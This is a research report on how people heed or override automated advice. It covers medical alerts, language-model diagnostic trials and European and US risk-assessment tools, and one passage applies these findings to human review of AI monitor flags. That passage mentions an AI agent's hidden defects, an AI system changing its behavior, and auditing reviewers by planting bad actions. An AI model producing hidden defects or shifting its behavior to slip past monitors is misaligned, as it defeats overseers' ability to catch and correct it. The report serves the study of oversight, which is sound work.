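Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accept fewer reminders when they receive more per visit, which supports the idea that volume matters. But they also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. This does not rule out an effect of volume on individual doctors, because a hospital with many alerts may have sicker patients and more alerts worth following.

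People seem to respond to a higher share of alarms when there are fewer of them, but reducing the number usually makes the alarms more precise too. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 participants worked with standard alarm limits and 15 with limits adjusted to the patient. The adjusted limits produced fewer alarms, and participants responded to a higher share of them. Participants who felt more overloaded addressed fewer alarms. The adjusted limits would also have removed irrelevant alarms, so the response rate may have been higher because there were fewer alarms or because more of them were relevant.

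A colonoscopy study gives clearer evidence that false alarms reduce the value of true ones. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* covered about 3,000 patients and two AI systems that point out possible polyps as the doctor works. Both systems detected every polyp when the software was tested alone, but only the one with fewer false alarms helped doctors find significantly more polyps than doctors without AI. The systems may have differed in other ways, but the other system's weaker result did not come from a failure to detect polyps.

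Time pressure could lead people to follow advice or dismiss it, depending on which is easier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who noticed a hidden defect in an AI agent's work tended to spend longer on the task. That suggests more time helps people notice defects, although finding one also gives them more to do.

When advice arrives may matter as much as how long the decider has to consider it. The FDA asks for a committee's opinion when it wants one, whereas alerts appear without being requested. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. One said that "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority".

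### How much effort and publicity matter

Requiring a little extra effort to respond to an alert seems to make little difference to whether people heed it. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested warnings about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with common painkillers. The trial randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to receive either the standard warning, which required no response, or a customized one that required a response. Clinicians heeded 28 percent of the standard warnings and 25 percent of the customized ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

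In an overlapping trial, members of the same team tested a much stronger alert for warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a "nearly hard stop" that came close to blocking the order. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent in a control group. The control group followed standard practice, so the extra effort may not explain the whole difference, but no other change discussed here had as large an effect.

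However, the stronger alert made four patients wait too long for a drug they needed. None came to harm, but the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because of the delays.

Publicity probably discourages overruling too. Meeker and colleagues tested this with doctors who prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that did not need them. An alert summarized the guideline and prompted the doctor to write a reason for continuing. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* explains that the reason went into the patient's record, where other providers could read it. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

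Unnecessary prescribing among these doctors fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. Most of that fall might have happened anyway, since the control group's rate also fell, from 24.1 to 13.1 percent. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* puts the effect of the written reasons at 7 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A smaller pilot study had found no effect.

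Writing a reason takes effort and exposes the doctor to criticism, so this result alone can't show which of the two mattered. But Meeker and colleagues also sent other doctors emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. The emails didn't make prescribing any harder, yet the rate still fell by about 5 percentage points more than in the control group, so doctors do seem to care how they compare with their colleagues. The alerts in this study were also unusually good, because guidelines clearly advised against the prescriptions. Publicity might have less effect when most alerts are wrong.

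### Which cases reach the adviser

The FDA chooses when to ask a committee, while medication software checks every order. That choice could raise the agency's override rate if it mainly sends committees its hardest cases, or lower the rate if it avoids meetings that might produce unwelcome advice. Selection therefore doesn't reliably explain why committees are followed more often than alerts.

Human advisers may also withhold advice they expect the decider to reject, which lowers their override rate. Medication software can't adapt this way unless someone reprograms it.

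### When uninformed deciders accept advice

Deciders need information to overrule an adviser sensibly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A boss who has the right to reverse every proposal may still approve them all because the employee who makes them knows much more.

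In their model, a boss and an employee look for a worthwhile project. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the employee does so with probability *e*. A boss who knows the answer chooses the best project for the boss, worth *B*. Otherwise, the boss accepts the employee's proposal, which is worth α*B* to the boss on average. The number α (alpha) is higher the more their interests agree. The boss's expected payoff is:

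*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of the boss's own investigation

An uninformed boss is right to accept an employee's proposal because it is worth something on average, while a project picked at random could be disastrous. The boss also has less reason to investigate when the employee is diligent and their interests are similar. A boss who is overloaded or short of time investigates even less, which leaves the employee with more real authority.

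This result holds only when advice is worth following blindly, and medication alerts often aren't. A doctor who knows only that most alerts are false would do better to ignore them all, unless missing a real problem would do serious harm. Lack of information can therefore cause both rubber-stamping and blanket dismissal. Which is better for an uninformed decider depends on whether the advice is right often enough, on average, that following it does less harm than ignoring it.

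But the FDA and judges in jury trials see the same evidence as their advisers, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they usually follow the advice. Doctors often have information the software lacks, which gives them good reasons to dismiss its alerts.

Aghion and Tirole suggest another reason to defer, which may apply to committees but not to software. Employees put less work into proposals if the boss often overrules them, so a boss may accept some imperfect proposals and intervene only in important matters. The FDA might lose the help of outside experts if it regularly ignored them, but medication software keeps producing alerts however often doctors dismiss them.

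The model also shows how little we can learn from the override rate by itself. In its simplest version, the boss overrules *E* × (1 − α) of the employee's proposals, where *E* is the share of proposals the boss investigates and α is the probability that the two prefer the same project. A boss who investigates everything and agrees with the employee 88 percent of the time would overrule 12 percent of proposals and make the right choice every time. A boss who investigates only a fifth of the proposals, and would reject 60 percent of them if fully informed, would also overrule 12 percent but would unknowingly approve many bad ones.

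### What an override rate can show

If we have a reliable estimate of precision, we can use the override rate to calculate the minimum number of errors a reviewer made. In the example with 90 true flags, the reviewer who performed like the Seoul doctors acted on only 61 flags, and so must have dismissed at least 29 true ones. The actual number was 49. If the reviewer had acted on exactly 90 flags, the minimum would have been zero, even though all 90 could have been false.

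A sudden change in the override rate is also a useful warning. The monitor may have become less precise, the AI system may have changed its behavior, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. An organization can't tell which without measuring the monitor's precision again.

As with medication alerts, tracking responses to true and false flags separately is more informative. Ideally, whoever checks a sample of flags to see which were true would not know the original decision. *From perception to response*, a review of patient monitoring in hospitals, recommends that studies report precision along with the underlying counts and how they decided which alerts were true. It also recommends recording whether staff acknowledged an alert, went to assess the patient and changed the treatment. Reviewers of AI flags could similarly record what evidence they opened and what they did in response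 to each flag.

Checking a sample of dismissed flags doesn't have to take long. The Seoul-like reviewer dismissed 1,028 flags, of which 49 were true, so an auditor who read 100 of them at random would expect to find about five true flags.

Problems that the monitor never flagged are much harder to find. The example has 10 among nearly 99,000 unflagged actions, and an auditor who read 1,000 of those actions would have about a 10 percent chance of finding any. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases into radiologists' work, as their study did, and count how many they miss. No radiologist reported recognizing an inserted mammogram during normal work. An AI company could plant bad actions in the same way, but only of kinds its staff had already thought of.

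## Do people trust advice from machines too much or too little?

People make both mistakes. When they estimate a number and then see someone else's answer, they usually move only about a third of the way toward it, even if it deserves more weight than their own. But in a 2025 trial, doctors who received faulty ChatGPT recommendations in half of their cases had a rate of correct diagnoses about 18 percentage points lower than doctors who received sound ones. People find it hard to tell good advice from bad, and they seem to do this best on tasks they already do well.

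### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists usually study advice with a method called the *judge-advisor system*. A participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise the first answer. The *weight on advice* measures how far the participant moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

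Suppose someone guesses that a distance is 400 kilometers, an adviser says 600, and the person settles on 460. The person has moved 60 of the possible 200 kilometers toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

If the adviser is as accurate as the participant and they make their mistakes independently, the best weight is 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice, because averaging the two estimates cancels some of their errors. Most people move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 37 percent of the way toward advisers described in neutral terms, 32 percent toward those who sounded unreliable and 48 percent toward those who sounded reliable. The participants'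 age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

Moving too little toward advice does only modest harm when the adviser is as good as the decider. Putting a weight of *w* on the advice multiplies the expected squared error of the first estimate by *w*² + (1 − *w*)². This factor is 0.50 at the best weight and 0.58 at a weight of 0.3, so the typical participant still gets most of the benefit. The harm is much greater when the adviser knows more. If the advice is exactly right, someone who moves 48 percent of the way toward it keeps 52 percent of the original error.

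A bigger concern is that participants gave advisers who sounded reliable only 16 points more weight than advisers who sounded unreliable. They were probably underweighting excellent advice and may have been overweighting poor advice.

One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. This would apply whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

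### Why some experiments find aversion and others appreciation

The best-known evidence that people distrust machines is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first, participants and a statistical model used the same admissions data to predict how business students had ranked in their class. Before the main task, each participant saw how well the model did on 15 students, how well they did themselves, both or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus was a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

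The model was more accurate than the participants in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they forecast students' results, and nearly twice as large when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Even people who had seen it outperform them tended to choose it less often. In the first airline study that drop could have been due to chance, but a larger repeat found a clear drop.

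It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. In the first study, its forecasts earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means they came within five percentiles of the right answer less than a fifth of the time. Participants' mistake was to overlook that their own forecasts were worse, earning only $1.38. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one.

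Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave participants identical advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice.

| What participants estimated | Labeled as an algorithm's advice | Labeled as people's advice |
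|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions on a music chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 other researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, those researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had the comparison groups in Dietvorst's studies, and those groups either preferred the model or had no clear preference. People therefore seem to start out willing to trust an algorithm and to lose confidence once they see it make mistakes.

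People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without a practice round and found that 88 percent of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 percent preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment, which would also affect how people treat a colleague's advice.

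People can also prefer a machine's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave some participants one randomly chosen person's estimate, and others an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The best weight to give the advice was about 0.5 for the person and nearly 1 for the algorithm, but participants gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34.

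Experts may give advice less weight than other people do. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on forecasts about Tesla's sales, cyber sanctions and Brexit. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. Among participants who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, though the test was small, with only three forecasts.

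More recent reviews suggest that attitudes depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants and found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who would rather see a human doctor about skin cancer, even if an AI system identifies it more accurately, because they want someone to understand their circumstances.

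These preferences may not last. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They say this resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

### Two ways to rely on a machine too much

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports healthy tissue as suspicious because software highlighted it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

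Meyer distinguished two kinds of trust, compliance with warnings and reliance on their absence, and the two errors come from too much of one or the other. We would expect false alarms mainly to reduce compliance and missed problems mainly to reduce reliance. But people get much better feedback on false alarms. A doctor who investigates a false alarm soon finds that nothing is wrong, but one who does nothing because the machine gave no warning may never learn that it missed a problem. A machine that misses many problems but seldom raises a false alarm could therefore keep its users' trust for a long time.

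The same person can trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others, so researchers need at least two measures. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, describe two that work when people record an answer before seeing the AI's. The first is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The second is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

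Suppose a doctor starts out wrong in 100 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 60 of them. The doctor also starts out right in 50 cases where the AI is wrong, but sticks with that answer in only 20. The doctor has trusted the AI too little 40 times and too much 30 times. An average over all 150 cases would not show these two kinds of error separately.

Agreement rates alone are even less informative. Campagner and colleagues examined four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81 percent of the time, but its effect on the quality of their decisions varied widely. In the MRI study, clinicians tended to stick to their first judgment, which limited any benefit from the AI.

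### Experts who receive wrong advice

Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

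| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists also rejected some correct suggestions. If the rates in the table applied to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers rated about 62 percent of them correctly and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. Copying every suggestion from the simulated AI would have given the correct rating 70 percent of the time, so the very experienced readers did about as well as they would have by copying it, and the inexperienced readers did worse.

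The gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, while incorrect advice made it significantly lower than it was without help.

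Doctors also follow wrong advice that they think comes from a person. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which radiologists and other doctors read chest X-rays with right or wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled doctors under either label, and it misled the non-radiologists more. "Automation bias" may therefore be a misleading name for part of the problem, since some of it is a general difficulty with rejecting plausible advice.

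Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that people give advice too little weight. In the estimation experiments, participants nearly always commit to an answer before they see the advice, which gives them something to defend, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could see the suggestion as they formed a view. Participants can also easily move part of the way toward a suggested number, but radiologists usually have to accept or reject a diagnosis.

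### Doctors and language models

In the first well-known trial of doctors using a language model, the doctors relied on it too little, if anything. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on written cases with or without the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

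The doctors gained almost nothing from having access to better answers than their own. They may have distrusted the model or not known how to get its best answers. Later trials were somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting that doctors benefit more when trained in AI.

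However, training did not stop doctors from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

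Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for doctors whose recommendations included planted errors. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. After statistical adjustment, the gap in correct diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

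The errors probably did more damage than this average suggests. If they affected only the three cases that contained them, the rate of correct diagnoses in those cases fell by about 37 points. Only about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger still. But every doctor in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so we can't tell how the group with planted errors would have done without AI.

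A similar trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that doctors' reliance on AI advice can be improved. The 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained planted errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw estimates of the advice's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

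Reading the AI's reasons may not help as much. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this with rare blood disorders. When the model's answer was biased, doctors' second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems, because a doctor who kept the same answer may have rightly ignored the model. The doctors also tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they had some sense of when the model was wrong.

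### When a person and an AI do better together

On average, a person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two would alone, although a person who makes good use of an AI should do better than either. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

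When people were more accurate than the AI, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so in the second case they were often overruling an AI that was more accurate than they were.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The design and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks. The first three rows of the table below give their figures. The other rows are estimates that assume people and the AI made their mistakes independently.

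| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI advice | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where only one of them would be right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those cases where the AI was the one that was right | 69% | 39% |
| Share of those cases where people with advice got the right answer | 60% | 86% |

Advice matters most when only one of the two, the person or the AI, is right. For hotel reviews, people would have got 69 percent of those cases right by always siding with the AI, but they got about 60 percent. For birds, the best fixed rule was to always ignore the AI, which would have got 61 percent right. People got about 86 percent, so they must have been good at recognizing which of the AI's answers to accept. The exact figures would change if people and the AI tended to struggle with the same images or reviews,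 but the contrast between the two tasks is too large for modest overlap to explain.

The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does with a flag, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference on average.

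Later medical evidence fits this pattern. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted by Medical Economics in August 2026, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. Jackson and colleagues found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than novices do, although the studies disagreed. This is compatible with Vaccaro's result, because novices have more room to improve but may still do worse than the AI would alone.

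Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's decision only if it contradicts the expert's first judgment, and that these disagreements take time to resolve even when the advice is good. They argue that an AI adviser should sometimes withhold its advice, and that a less accurate AI can be more useful than a more accurate one if it performs well on the cases the expert tends to get wrong.

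### What will change as AI improves

Vaccaro's experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and Goh's trial used a model far weaker than today's. Their scores for AI alone are out of date, as are their findings about which tasks people did better than AI. If people with the final say continue to lower accuracy on tasks that AI does better, they will do so on more tasks as AI improves.

People's tendency to overvalue their own opinions and doctors' difficulty in rejecting plausible but wrong advice are more likely to last, because both also occur with human advisers. Distrust after seeing an algorithm fail is harder to predict. People may become more tolerant of mistakes as they get used to AI, or they may see fewer mistakes.

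The harm from automation bias depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group were faulty, which is useful for measuring the bias but a much higher share than a good system would produce. If faulty advice lowers the rate of correct diagnoses by 37 points and occurs in one case out of 20, the overall rate falls by less than two points. A hospital might reasonably accept that in return for better advice in the other 19 cases. But if the doctor's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the overall rate is the wrong measure, because the doctor would be just as likely to miss each mistake when mistakes are rare.

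As machines become more accurate, their remaining mistakes could also become harder to catch. Dratsch and colleagues established trust with only ten correct suggestions, and a good system might produce hundreds in a row. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when advice is hard to check, and a stronger AI may handle problems whose answers its users can't easily check.

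People may also lose skill. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that people who are good at a task know better when to trust an AI, doctors who lose skill will also get worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

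## Does requiring officials to review an algorithm's recommendation prevent rubber-stamping?

Requiring officials to review a recommendation does not by itself prevent rubber-stamping. Job counselors in Poland could overrule the software that classified unemployed people, but they changed 0.58 percent of its results. Spanish police and Catalan prison staff change about 5 percent of the risk levels they review. American judges depart from pretrial risk scores much more often, but in one large city, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

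### Three European records

Prison staff in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate several risks, including violent reoffending and self-harm. They interview inmates every six months and enter the answers, and a formula calculates a risk level. About 100 staff members, known as validators, then decide whether that level fits the information their colleagues entered. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice official, Jordi Camps, who said validators agreed with the algorithm in 95 percent of cases, "if not more". Camps did not say whether validators raised or lowered the other levels, or how much work a change took.

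Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a 35-item form, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. According to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), officers may not lower the level and may raise it only because of circumstances that the form does not cover. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites officials as saying that police accept about 95 percent of the scores. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes the same figure to a 2014 study, so the figure may describe a much older version of the system.

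Poland's job centers profiled every unemployed person between 2014 and 2019. The software combined eight facts from the person's file with 16 answers that a counselor entered during an interview, added up the points and chose one of three profiles. People in the middle profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those with the worst scores, about a third of people profiled, lost access to most training and job programs. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports an override rate of 0.58 percent, based on labor ministry statistics. Later figures stayed below 4 percent.

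| | RisCanvi, Catalonia | VioGén, Spain | Profiling, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change the result | About 100 validators | Police officers | Job counselors |
| Direction | Not disclosed | Upward only | To another profile |
| What a change took | Not disclosed | A risk the form did not cover | A typed justification, which the system logged |
| Share changed | 5% or less | About 5% | 0.58% |
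| What the result affected | Leave, transfers and parole | Police protection | Access to training and job programs |

### What a low override rate can hide

A validator can easily agree with a tool 95 percent of the time if the tool gives nearly every case the same answer. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit that the Catalan justice department published, found that the short version of RisCanvi's scale for violent reoffending rated about 5 percent of the people who did not reoffend as high risk, and 16 percent of those who did. Since few inmates reoffend violently, a validator who marked everyone as low risk without reading anything would match the tool about 94 percent of the time.

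Officials can also agree with a risk level without acting on it. Camps said that a rating, whether low or high, does not determine whether an inmate is released. That caution is sensible, because Martínez Garay and colleagues found that RisCanvi identifies low-risk inmates fairly well but gives many high ratings to people who do not reoffend. It isn't clear that validators would improve the ratings by changing more of them. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

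VioGén lets officers raise a risk rating but not lower it, so the 95 percent of ratings they accept includes an unknown number they thought were too high. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the same figure that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm, since a woman's protection depends on her score. To judge that, we would need to know how many ratings the officers should have raised.

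According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8 percent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those it rated at low risk have reported further harm. In a sample of 407 cases that Martínez Garay and colleagues describe, 52 percent of women had a negligible rating and 39 percent a low one. If that mix is typical, officers who could foresee every case of further harm would have raised the risk level for up to a tenth of all women, about twice as many as they did. Real officers can't predict harm that well, and women at low risk already receive some protection, so the gap could reflect rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it.

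The homicides are even harder to interpret. The New York Times found that 55 of the 98 women in a judicial review of killings had a negligible or low rating. That is 56 percent, compared with about 90 percent of women in the sample of 407. Women with higher ratings were therefore roughly seven times as likely to be killed as those with lower ratings, although the two groups come from different years. VioGén gave officers useful information, but it also rated many women in mortal danger as fairly safe. To find them, an officer would have had to pick out about one case in 3,000.

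Staff can also influence a result before the software calculates it. The Polish questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so one counselor ticked "too much competition" if the person only lacked an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Others made sure homeless people ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. Two Spanish police officers told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the VioGén form requires some judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An official who can adjust the answers has less need to override the result, and an override rate does not count those adjustments.

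### Why Polish counselors seldom changed a profile

Even so, Poland is the clearest case of rubber-stamping among the three. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. Counselors who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification, and a message warned them that the system recorded every change. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

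Counselors overrode the profiling software in 0.58 percent of cases, which works out to one or two changes each, with an average of 234 unemployed people per counselor. Trust in the software doesn't explain why they deferred so often. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centers called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. And 49.3 percent of counselors had overruled the software at least once, so they knew they could.

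Counselors had little reason to defer to the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire and a statistician later revised it slightly. The score had little in common with models that predict who will find work. Every woman received an extra point toward a worse profile, and anyone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received four. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, so the counselor's review was often their only protection.

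### Judges who ignore risk scores

American judges use risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial and on what terms. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) analyzed more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a score. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Judges released 29 percent of defendants immediately without money bail, compared with the about 90 percent they would have released if they had followed the recommendations.

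The law changed how judges set bail at first, but they drifted back toward their old habits. Overall releases rose only slightly, as did missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the algorithm's default recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate risk scores.

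Lack of time can't fully explain why Polish counselors deferred and Kentucky judges didn't, because the judges often set bail over the telephone within minutes. Both groups also had to give reasons. But judges are independent, and no supervisor reviews each departure. They may also fear public blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and be tempted to override in the harsher direction, as Alabama's elected judges did in death penalty cases. Another explanation is that many American tools rely largely on age and criminal records, so a judge who disagrees can't adjust the answers and has to depart from the result openly.

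A high override rate doesn't show whether a score influences the decisions that agree with it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested for such influence in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the defendant's PSA risk score in about half of nearly 1,900 cases and decided the rest without it. The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward. There was weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores.

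So when the judge in Dane County agreed with the PSA, it was mostly because the judge would have made the same decision without it. We have no comparable trial for RisCanvi, VioGén or the Polish system, so we can't tell how much of officials' agreement with those systems was deference.

### Did the judges' overrides improve outcomes?

It is hard to check whether a judge was right to detain someone, because a person in jail can't skip court or commit a new crime outside. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this by studying a city that assigned bail judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their cases showed how defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed tend to behave after release.

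The researchers could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. For 90 percent of the judges, the defendants they released got into no less trouble than the algorithm's choices would have, and most of these judges chose their overrides no better than chance would have. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events, than the other judges did.

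In Dane County, by contrast, the judge was right, on average, to keep an independent view. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the trial to compare the judge with the PSA. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but following them automatically would have made those decisions worse.

The two studies used different tools in different places, and the Dane County trial covers very few decision makers in one court. The judge there could resemble the successful 10 percent of judges in the other study. The studies together suggest that the value of an override depends heavily on who makes it and how good the score is. A general rule that judges should defer more would help in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied but do harm in Dane County.

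### Call screeners and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether officials notice when an algorithm goes wrong. The county's child welfare hotline uses a score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the fault fed wrong values into the calculation, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the correct scores and compares them with the ones screeners saw.

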